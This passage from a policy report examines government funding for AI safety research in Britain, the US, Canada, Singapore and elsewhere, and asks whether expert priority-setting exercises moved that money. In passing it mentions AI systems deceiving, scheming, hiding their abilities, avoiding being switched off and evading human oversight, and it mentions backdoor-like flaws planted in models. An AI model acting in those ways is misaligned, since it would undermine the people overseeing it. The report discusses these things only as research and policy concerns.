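All three teams are based in North America. The institute chose them to show the variety of the projects, so they may not be typical, but the call was deliberately open to applicants from any country. A programme like this can increase alignment research worldwide and still do little to change what British universities study.

It's unclear how much of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, several charities, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The institute gave a figure only for OpenAI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now runs the research councils, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), both British public bodies, are also backers. Adding the project's £27 million to the budgets of the institute, UKRI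 and ARIA would therefore count some money twice.

In February the AI Security Institute promised another round for the summer of 2026, but it later said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year and that other academic grants would follow. Scientists tend to return to their old subjects when targeted funding ends, so a gap between rounds could undo part of what the first one achieved.

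The AI Security Institute's earlier grants were smaller. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and institutions such as hospitals and financial markets as they adopt AI. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on misuse of AI and on stopping critical systems from failing.

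### Safeguarded AI and the wider British total

ARIA, an agency that backs ambitious and risky research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to obtain mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, ARIA announced it in 2024 with £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's opening sum. The budget covers several years, and ARIA can change a programme midway, so the amount that reaches researchers may differ. ARIA's budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, which would allow more safety work if its programme directors want it.

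UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026–2030, its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute's £240 million for the same four years would be 13 per cent of the two sums together. Safety's true share could be lower, because UKRI also spends on AI through its general budget and a good deal of the institute's money goes on advising governments, or higher, because some UKRI grants must also concern safety. Even so, the British government seems to devote a much larger part of its AI research money to safety than the 2 per cent one would infer from the count of papers.

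### The American centre

The Biden administration opened the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's fiscal 2026 budget comes from an act signed on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the explanatory statement that Congress attached to the act. NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and the centre receives "up to $10,000,000".

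The $55 million for NIST's AI work is a minimum, while the $10 million for the centre is a maximum, so the centre could receive less. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST treated the $10 million as part of the $55 million. The $10 million is 0.3 per cent of the previous year's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research, and the $55 million is 1.7 per cent. NIST's AI work also includes general measurement science, so 1.7 per cent probably overstates the share for safety. Neither percentage includes any safety grants from the National Science Foundation.

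Members of both parties want to increase the centre's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised money each year, and it had not settled the 2027 budget in November. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a stopgap law was keeping agencies funded until 11 December.

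The same committee voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and tools. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced research might happen only inside large companies. Although the resource is for AI research in general, it could help safety researchers more than a modest grant would, since a study of how large models behave may cost more in computing than in salaries.

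Meanwhile the centre has become less useful to outside researchers. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its test results and had no permanent leader (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its director had lasted only days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Other scientists cannot check or build on unpublished tests, though these may help the government decide what to do about a particular model.

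The Associated Press put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This fits the planned £60 million (about $80 million), so the comparison leaves out October's increase. Even without that increase, Britain was spending roughly 60 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

The US government is increasing its AI spending in another area, with a $5 billion pledge to use AI to speed up science. That is 500 times the centre's yearly budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) also reports that in July Congress questioned the White House's science adviser about cuts, with overall federal research funding due to fall in 2027.

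### Canada, the European Union and Asia

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, for a national AI safety institute. That is less than the American centre receives, but Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one. The Alignment Project's total may also include some of this money, since the Canadian institute is one of the project's backers.

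Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre it had already founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan placed its institute inside an existing government agency for information technology in 2024. In both countries, comparing budgets before and after the new institute would therefore be a poor guide to how much extra safety research resulted.

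The main job of the European Union's AI Office is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. EU funding for research on subjects such as robustness comes through Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, where it is mixed with much other work on AI. British researchers can also apply because the British government pays to take part. DSIT planned £2.1 billion for EU programmes in 2026–27, so some safety research in Britain is funded through the EU and appears in no British safety budget.

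China is the hardest country to assess. In 2025 it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing universities and research institutes, whose own budgets presumably pay for most of the work. A low published figure would therefore be weak evidence that China does little safety research.

### Comparisons with private money

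The planned budgets of the British institute, the American centre and the Canadian institute total about $100 million a year, excluding October's increase and ARIA's programme. The British institute accounts for over four-fifths of that. Stanford HAI estimates that private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly 3,000 times the three budgets combined.

Private AI investment is not directly comparable with public research funding, because companies spend investors' money on chips, data centres, sales staff and running their products as well as on research. Private investment is about 87 times the $3.3 billion of federal research, a ratio that greatly overstates the gap in research spending. Stanford HAI compares private investment with $20.4 billion of public grants and contracts, but that total covers the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, while the private figure is for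 one year. Neither public total has much to do with safety in particular.

Governments and companies also fund different kinds of research. CSIS argues that public money typically pays for early ideas that companies later turn into products, so more public research leads to more private research rather than replacing it. It names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as subjects that bring companies little short-term return. On this view, the government should have spent far more. In 2021 a national commission recommended raising non-defence AI research funding to $16 billion by fiscal 2025, but actual spending was about a fifth of that. The argument is weaker for alignment work that customers already want.

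There seems to be no reliable estimate of what AI companies spend on safety. To produce one, companies would first have to agree on what to count, since the same engineers often make a model safer and more useful at the same time. Companies' promises are not much of a guide to their spending either. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to aligning highly capable systems, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year.

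Companies would match the $100 million of the three public institutes by spending roughly 0.035 per cent of 2025's private investment on safety. They almost certainly spend more, since several employ whole safety teams. Public programmes are therefore probably a small part of all spending on AI safety research, although they may be a large part of the funding for research that companies do not control.

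Charities are the other source of such money, and they are smaller than one might expect. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this work, paid for about $12 million of technical research on alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's opening £15 million, worth about $20 million, was more than that, though grant-holders will spend it over more than one year. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer notes.)

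Companies also help fund some public programmes. OpenAI's £5.6 million is a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and the British institute tests OpenAI's models. Expert reviewers chose the projects, which limits donors' influence, but the next round may depend on the same donors.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of credits for their models, twice the £100 million that the government is putting in. The credits cost the companies only the computing behind them, so £200 million at list prices is worth less than the same sum in cash. The laboratory can spend the credits only on the two companies' models, not on hiring staff.

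## Expert priority-setting exercises on AI and what followed them

Governments can credit an expert exercise with this spending only if officials had its results, or a draft, before committing the money. In April 2023, British ministers announced £100 million for the body that became the AI Security Institute. The government's foresight staff did not publish their first paper on the most advanced AI systems until that October.

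### How Britain got its institute

The £100 million was for a taskforce on foundation models, large AI systems like those behind ChatGPT that can be adapted to many tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Foundation Model Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but the spending plans focused mostly on adoption and on building Britain's own capability.

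Ministers had announced the taskforce in March, in an update to their foreign and defence strategy, and modelled it on the one that bought Covid vaccines. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, advised on its development until ministers found a leader. They chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written a yearly review of AI since 2018 and would report directly to Donelan and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

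Meanwhile, in March, a large group of AI researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a few days later all three signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park in November, and the UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's founding to the same month.

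The £100 million came a month before the company warnings, so the warnings cannot have prompted it. But they probably help explain why a body that ministers created largely to spread the use of AI ended up testing it for dangers.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which now runs the Foresight programme, was consulting experts during the same months. Between April and September its staff spoke to more than 50 people for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, which acknowledges that they often had "unreasonable deadlines". The paper describes capabilities, risks and five possible futures. It does not rank research topics, and officials labelled it as not government policy. The closest it comes to a research priority is a remark that agreed measures of dangerous characteristics did not yet exist and would be useful.

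The new institute made testing its main job, which fits that remark. But it opened within weeks of the paper, about as fast as the research councils responded to the foresight panels in 1995. Officials may have seen drafts over the summer, so GO-Science could have had some effect on the taskforce's change of aim, though it had none on the original sum.

Other countries set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summits. The American government announced its institute during the Bletchley meeting, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Canada promised C$50 million for its institute in April 2024. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), published by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that receives part of the money, links the promise to the declaration countries signed at Bletchley. Canada opened its institute in November 2024,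 days before the first meeting of an international network of such institutes.

### Scenarios for officials

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) expands on the five futures in an earlier paper. The office consulted over 70 people from industry, universities and government for the two documents. Staff began with five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and who would control it, and took two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

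That vote was about which stories would be useful to policy-makers, so it cannot guide a research budget. The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, because officials are supposed to test their own plans against them. GO-Science named three areas where action looked worthwhile in every scenario: reducing bias, improving AI skills and cooperating with other countries. None is a research programme, though reducing bias would need some research. GO-Science admitted that it had produced the scenarios quickly to inform the summit and might have missed evidence.

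The newest government exercise is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. GO-Science made it with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, and staff from 12 departments, including the Treasury, joined the workshops. The outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge. The team kept the method, made job losses a separate, sixth factor, and rewrote all the evidence because leading systems had gone in two years from handling software tasks of about four minutes to tasks of about 12 hours.

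In "Slow Burn", one of the new scenarios, a market correction comes in 2028, AI progress slows after that year, and cuts in investment hold back safety research. An official could use the scenario to ask whether public funding should rise when private funding falls. The one worked example that GO-Science published is about health care rather than research funding. In it, the health department took three of the scenarios, assumed that AI would become very capable, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about what each future would mean for hospitals and care.

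The Treasury gave the institute its extra £120 million four months after the scenarios appeared. The scenarios may have influenced that decision, since Treasury staff had been in the workshops and this time the funding came after the exercise. However, the institute had helped to write the scenarios and would presumably have made its case to the Treasury without them. No public statement seems to link the funding to the scenarios.

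### The international report and Canada's calls

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the evidence, to be led by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 researchers and officials, according to Hemmadi (2025) in the Canadian business publication The Logic. Thirty-three governments backed it. Twenty-nine backed the 2026 edition, though that count covers only national governments and the earlier one may have been broader. The report sets out what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and what might reduce the danger, but it does not rank research topics.

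Canada is the clearest case of a funder using the International AI Safety Report. CIFAR runs a C$27 million research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025), the programme's directors said that the report guided their first choice of topics. In October 2025 the programme opened a directed call for social scientists and humanities scholars. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) defines the call's scope partly by the implications of advanced AI "outlined in the final International AI Safety Report 2025".

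This is an explicit citation in a funding document, which most of the older exercises could not show. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects at up to C$70,000 a year for two years, a total of at most C$840,000, or only 3 per cent of the programme. The report defines the scope of the call but does not affect the scoring. Reviewers gave 35 per cent of the marks for potential social impact and 25 per cent for originality, and applicants also had to explain how they fitted the institute's own priority areas.

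The report probably had little effect on the programme's first topics. In November 2024, before the final edition came out, CIFAR (2024) listed the detection of AI-generated content, the evaluation of advanced models and privacy as work that Canada's experts had already started. Two months later, Hemmadi's list of the programme's first topics also included AI-generated content and privacy. CIFAR may have drawn on the report's interim edition, published in May 2024, but Canadian researchers were also already strong in these subjects.

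The programme also drew selectively on the report. Bengio's team covered the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, but the programme's directors initially set aside the risk from AI far more intelligent than humans. The October call then listed alignment among the institute's priorities.

The people overlap as well. Bengio was scientific director of Mila in Montreal, one of three institutes helping to steer the CIFAR programme, and one of the programme's two directors held a chair at Mila. The programme would have had Mila's advice even if Bengio had never written a report.

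By the end of 2025 it had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), an average of C$200,000 each.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government asked experts what to study, gathering more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had prepared a draft, which the participants commented on in writing and in person. Singapore AISI (2025), the country's safety institute, posted the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), on 8 May.

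The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts technical research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them in use. It describes problems that need work in each area but does not rank them. The committee kept only points on which most participants agreed, so a promising idea with few supporters would have dropped out, as it can in a Delphi survey.

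The committee took much of its draft from existing agendas of funders and companies, including UK AISI, the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When UK AISI opened the Alignment Project two months later, any resemblance to the Consensus could therefore have come from the institute's own earlier agenda. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the project's own Research Priorities document sets the full scope of what it funds, and UK AISI told applicants that it particularly welcomed proposals in those areas.

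Singapore's own funding is hard to trace to the Consensus. AI Singapore, a national programme, announced a directed grant call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference. Its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) lists four themes, one of which is the control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Alignment and safety come under that theme. Each project could receive up to S$1.2 million over three years.

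In January 2026 Singapore's government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research over five years. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026), the digital minister mentioned the Consensus in passing while describing a week at Davos, then presented the plan "against such a backdrop". The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026), lists responsible AI as one of four priorities for fundamental research, but its main text does not mention the Consensus. Responsible AI would probably have been on the list without the Consensus, because Singapore had cared about it for years.

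| Funding decision | Date | Expert document | Date | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, £100 million | April 2023 | *Future risks of frontier AI* | October 2023 | Money came first |
| Canadian institute, C$50 million | April 2024 | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Money came first |
| Canada's first research call | February 2025 | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Directors said the report guided them |
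| Singapore call with an agent safety theme | April 2025 | Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Money came first |
| UK Alignment Project, over £15 million | July 2025 | Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Institute used its own list |
| Canada's social science call, up to C$840,000 | October 2025 | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Call cites the report |
| Singapore research plan, over S$1 billion | January 2026 | Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Minister mentioned it |

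The organisers of the second conference, in May 2026, were more open about wanting it to lead to funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the conference was held "to drive investment by private and public actors". Participants came from 13 countries. The new edition moves societal resilience, meaning preparation for AI failures and misuse that are not prevented, from a subsection to a fourth main area because incidents had multiplied. It also has a short guide for policy-makers that regroups the research under seven headings, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, mental health and loss of control.

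The guide's entry on AI-generated child abuse images is unusually helpful to a funder. The experts judged the science comparatively mature and said the obstacles were a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that people can strip out. A ministry with a little money could conclude that new research there would achieve less than enforcement. Few of the other entries indicate where extra money would be wasted. The guide's headings together cover so much of the field that nearly any safety project fits at least one, so a ministry could describe its existing grants as a response to the Consensus, as the British research councils did with foresight.

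### Surveys that put topics in order

GO-Science warned in 2023 that surveys of AI experts often have small, biased samples and poor design. The few surveys that try to rank safety work have some of these faults, but they are more relevant to funders' decisions than the government exercises are.

The most relevant exercise is *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in May 2025. They divided technical safety and security research into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the best-known papers on each topic. The 53 who replied scored topics from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the topic's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two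 years would produce significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each topic a "promise" score out of 25.

| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
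| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A single rating could change the order. If one of the three people who gave the top topic full marks for importance had given it a 4, its average importance would fall to 4.67 and its promise score to 19.83, which would put it third. The fourth-placed topic is probably the safest choice in the table because nine people rated it. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

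They are also encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable. That is weak evidence, because respondents chose which topics to rate and the survey asked them to rate only those they knew. Specialists tend to rate their own subjects highly, as the Japanese survey on manipulating atoms showed, and this survey had no wider group of respondents to compare them with.

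The second question is still the right one for dividing a budget, because it separates topics that matter from topics where a modest grant would help. Eight topics scored high on importance and low on tractability, among them protecting the chips and files that hold a model, and working out how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments leave these to programmes larger than $10 million and spend smaller sums on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and places to test groups of agents. The £27 million Alignment Project (about $36 million) would cover three or four of the 105 topics at the scale the survey assumed.

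*AI Security Priorities* (2026) tries to compare costs with benefits in another way. At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society refined possible priorities and scored their importance. Seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. The organisers combined the scores to identify the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective. Using different people to judge importance and difficulty should reduce the chance that enthusiasm for a subject raises both scores. However, twenty-one experts is a small group, and the priorities include practical action as well as research.

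Only one of these studies is a true Delphi survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The experts thought dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The definition of catastrophe is wide. It includes a million deaths, but also a loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

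The experts ranked risks, and such a ranking is a poor guide to setting a research budget. Competition between companies and between states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, but more alignment grants would do little to slow that competition. Environmental harm was one of five risks that the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even after sensible precautions. The Canadian programme, however, had decided not to fund research on AI's environmental effects, to conserve its resources.

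No government appears to have cited any of these three studies when awarding research money. The two from 2026 are only a few months old. The O'Brien survey has had more time to influence funding, but it mainly recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities, which the British institute was already doing before the first questionnaire went out.

### The case for a common vocabulary

Defenders of these exercises can reasonably say that moving money was never their main purpose. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, called a shared understanding of the risks "essential". Researchers, companies and ministries that use the same words can agree on what a grant is for, compare results and notice gaps. A shared understanding also makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. The Singapore committee argued that AI developers lose little by sharing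 some safety research, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about air accidents. The 2026 conference brought together staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University.

There is some evidence that the vocabulary spreads. The Singapore committee took its definition of an AI system from the international report and modelled its three areas on the report's structure. CIFAR used the report to avoid defining advanced AI and its risks from scratch. Britain's health department reused GO-Science's scenarios. This reuse saved effort, and it resembles the best-supported finding about Hungary's foresight programme, which is that officials borrowed its text because it was at hand.

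In early 2025, many AI experts outside these meetings were still unfamiliar with the specialist terms of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The survey came out only weeks after the first full international report, too early to show what the report achieved. It suggests that a directed funding call full of specialist terms would put off some of the researchers a funder most wants to attract.

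Ministers also seem to have influenced the foresight team's vocabulary. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the next year GO-Science renamed the "Safety" factor in its scenarios "Security", saying the new title was clearer. The team then offered its scenarios to all departments as a shared baseline.

The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the same people wrote them. Bengio led the international report and sat on both Singapore committees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, contributed to the 2025 Consensus, advised on GO-Science's 2026 scenarios and co-authored the Delphi study. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also co-authored the Delphi study. A priority that appears in all five documents may therefore have the support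 of perhaps two independent groups.

A common list could still help ministries count their safety research, which they cannot do reliably by keyword. If grant-holders had to choose the heading in the Singapore Consensus that best described their project, officials could add up spending by topic and see which headings nobody was funding. Some researchers would choose a fashionable heading for old work, so somebody would have to check a sample. No funder seems to have tried this.

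## Where the older record fits AI safety and where it does not

Governments have mostly found money for AI safety research before they had an expert document to justify it. Anyone who recommends a national foresight exercise on the subject therefore has to argue from the older record, roughly like this:

- Foresight exercises have sometimes moved public research money.
- AI safety research gets too little public money.
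- So a foresight exercise could help it get more.

Foresight exercises have moved research money when someone who controlled the money was waiting for the results. British foresight in the 1990s redirected less than 2 per cent of the research councils' money, even on a generous count. Foresight did more in Ireland, Luxembourg and Germany, where the sponsor had a research budget or was about to get one. Havas and colleagues call "interested customers with absorptive capacity" a precondition for any effect on policy, meaning officials who want the results and have time to use them. Evidence that foresight sometimes moves money is too weak to show a minister that a new exercise would probably move enough to be worth the trouble.

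The argument also depends on the unstated premise that money is short because nobody has agreed what to spend it on. If officials have a budget but do not know which projects to fund, a ranked list helps them. It helps much less if ministers understand the subject but would rather pay for hospitals, or if there are too few researchers to hire.

The United States has tried something similar for AI as a whole. In 2021 a national commission called for non-defence AI research funding to double every year and reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. By fiscal 2025 spending had still not reached $4 billion, the level this path implied for fiscal 2023. The commission had official standing and asked for a specific sum, but it did not control any agency's budget. It was not a foresight exercise, so the comparison is imperfect, but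 a panel on a narrower and less popular subject seems unlikely to have done better.

### Companies own most of the computing power

Even an exercise with a willing customer would face conditions that the British panels of 1994 did not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In another Epoch AI dataset, the private sector's share of computing capacity doubled from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Most people with new AI doctorates also go to companies. In the 1990s a ministry could hope to redirect a field by changing its grants, but in AI those grants fund only a small part of the research.

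Universities can use chips without owning them, however. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, and cloud companies rent theirs out. Access to the models is harder to get. Researchers can study the inner workings of a model that anyone can download, but for the strongest systems they depend on the company's permission. A foresight panel cannot grant that permission, so it should ask whether outsiders can do the work on each topic.

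One reply is that public money matters most where companies underinvest. CSIS points out that American agencies paid for the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, long before anyone could sell them. This is a good argument for public spending on work such as interpretability, but a weaker one for foresight exercises, because it would equally support a grant programme designed without them.

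Another reply is that a small sum can make a large difference to a small field. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* reports that UKRI will raise its yearly spending on quantum technologies from £84 million to £118 million over the spending review period. The extra £34 million is about 0.3 per cent of a total budget of almost £10 billion, but it raises quantum funding by 40 per cent. The same sum would probably increase AI safety funding by a larger percentage. But a field is often small because few people work in it, in which case part of the new money goes on higher pay.

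### Twenty months is a long time in AI

Japan's latest foresight survey took about 20 months from the first questionnaire to the final report. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, a rate that would increase it about sixfold in 20 months. More chips do not by themselves make a research topic obsolete, but Britain's Government Office for Science had to rewrite all the evidence for its AI scenarios after two years. A funder working from a 20-month-old list of research topics would face a similar problem.

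Shorter exercises already exist. The Singapore conference of 2025 published its research priorities 12 days after it met, and the organisers repeated the exercise a year later. Government AI safety institutes also share what they learn through an international network they set up in November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network's members held workshops in San Diego in 2025, alongside a large AI conference, to agree on good practice in model evaluation and identify open questions. They met again in Seoul and published a best-practice document.

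These exercises were quick partly because a small group prepared the material or because the subject was narrow. None of them had a budget already set aside to act on its results. A two-day workshop also cannot involve as many people as Ireland's twelve-month exercise did, which is a disadvantage if Havas and colleagues are right that broad participation makes people willing to carry out a plan.

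Even so, a three-month exercise would no longer be the slowest part of the process, since the Alignment Project took about seven months to choose its grants and the research itself takes years. Those delays affect every kind of grant programme, so they are not a reason to prefer one without foresight.

### Who would want the results?

The programmes of the 1990s aimed to increase economic growth, so companies had a reason to support them. AI safety research mostly aims to prevent certain accidents, which gives companies less reason to contribute.

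British ministers have responded by presenting safety as a condition for growth. HM Treasury justified its October package partly on the grounds that it "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". The research funders are under similar pressure. In July 2026 the government broke up its science department and moved responsibility for science to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose brief includes reindustrialisation. UKRI promises that its AI strategy will turn research into better products and public services. Of the five areas it gives as examples, explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems (in which a person checks or approves what the AI does) are close to safety. A foresight panel could therefore argue for safety work within a growth strategy, but it would tend to win support for the parts that companies already want.

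The flooding project is a better precedent. It had no significant industrial customer, but it had a government department with a budget to settle. For AI, regulation might create a customer of this kind. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would consider using a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They also promised details of support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. If a hospital had to show that its AI agents were under control, it would want tools for doing so, and somebody would have to do the research behind them. But the law would create that demand, and foresight could at most help decide which tools to develop first.

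### Governments keep renaming the subject

The government might also stop using the term "AI safety" while an expert panel on the subject is still running. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes the British institute's renaming as a definite shift in subject. Commenters quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* objected that safety covers more than security does. When the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, its new brief was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). By December the international network had dropped the word as well, and the UK government, as its coordinator, said the change reflected long-term priorities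 and the pace of AI development.

The British and American institutes have changed in different ways, which a funder could not tell from their new names. Britain opened its £15 million alignment call a few months after it took "safety" out of its institute's name, and its ministers now speak openly about losing control of AI systems. The American centre has kept testing models but has stopped publishing the results.

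Renaming does more damage to priority lists and spending records. Grant-holders describe their work in the current vocabulary, so the same project might count as safety in 2024, security in 2025 and measurement in 2026, and a chart of spending on any one of these would show a rise or fall that never happened. Ministers also stop backing a list if they come to associate its title with their predecessors. Havas and colleagues conclude that political support for foresight should be both "strong" and "distant", which they admit is difficult. A list that describes what researchers would do, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities, would at least remain usable after a change of name.

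### Other ways to get the same research

The simplest alternative to foresight is to persuade the Treasury directly. In October the AI Security Institute gained £120 million, three times what the Foresight Challenge and its successor handed out. The sum is still larger after adjusting for inflation, as prices have roughly doubled since. Hürriyet Daily News links the decision to pressure on governments after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Such incidents seem to have prompted ministers to act faster than expert panels usually do, although the institute would presumably have asked for more money anyway. A direct grant sets the amount but lets the recipient choose what to research. It may also shrink when public alarm fades.

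A mission agency has its own budget and lets programme directors choose subjects and projects. Popp and colleagues found that the American energy agency ARPA-E moved scientists' research further than ordinary grants did, so this is probably the best of these methods for drawing people in from other fields. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on one director's judgement. ARIA planned to spend £59 million on mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour, whereas a foresight panel would probably have spread the money more widely. That would have been less risky, but less likely to produce something unexpected.

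Prizes suit problems where success is easy to check. In the eighteenth century the British government offered a prize for a way to find longitude at sea, and judges could test an entry by putting it on a ship. A government could run a similar contest for software that detects hidden flaws planted in a model, because the organisers would know where the flaws were. It could not do this for alignment in general, since there is no agreed test of whether a very capable system is aligned. Prizes also pay only at the end, so they favour entrants who already have money and computing power.

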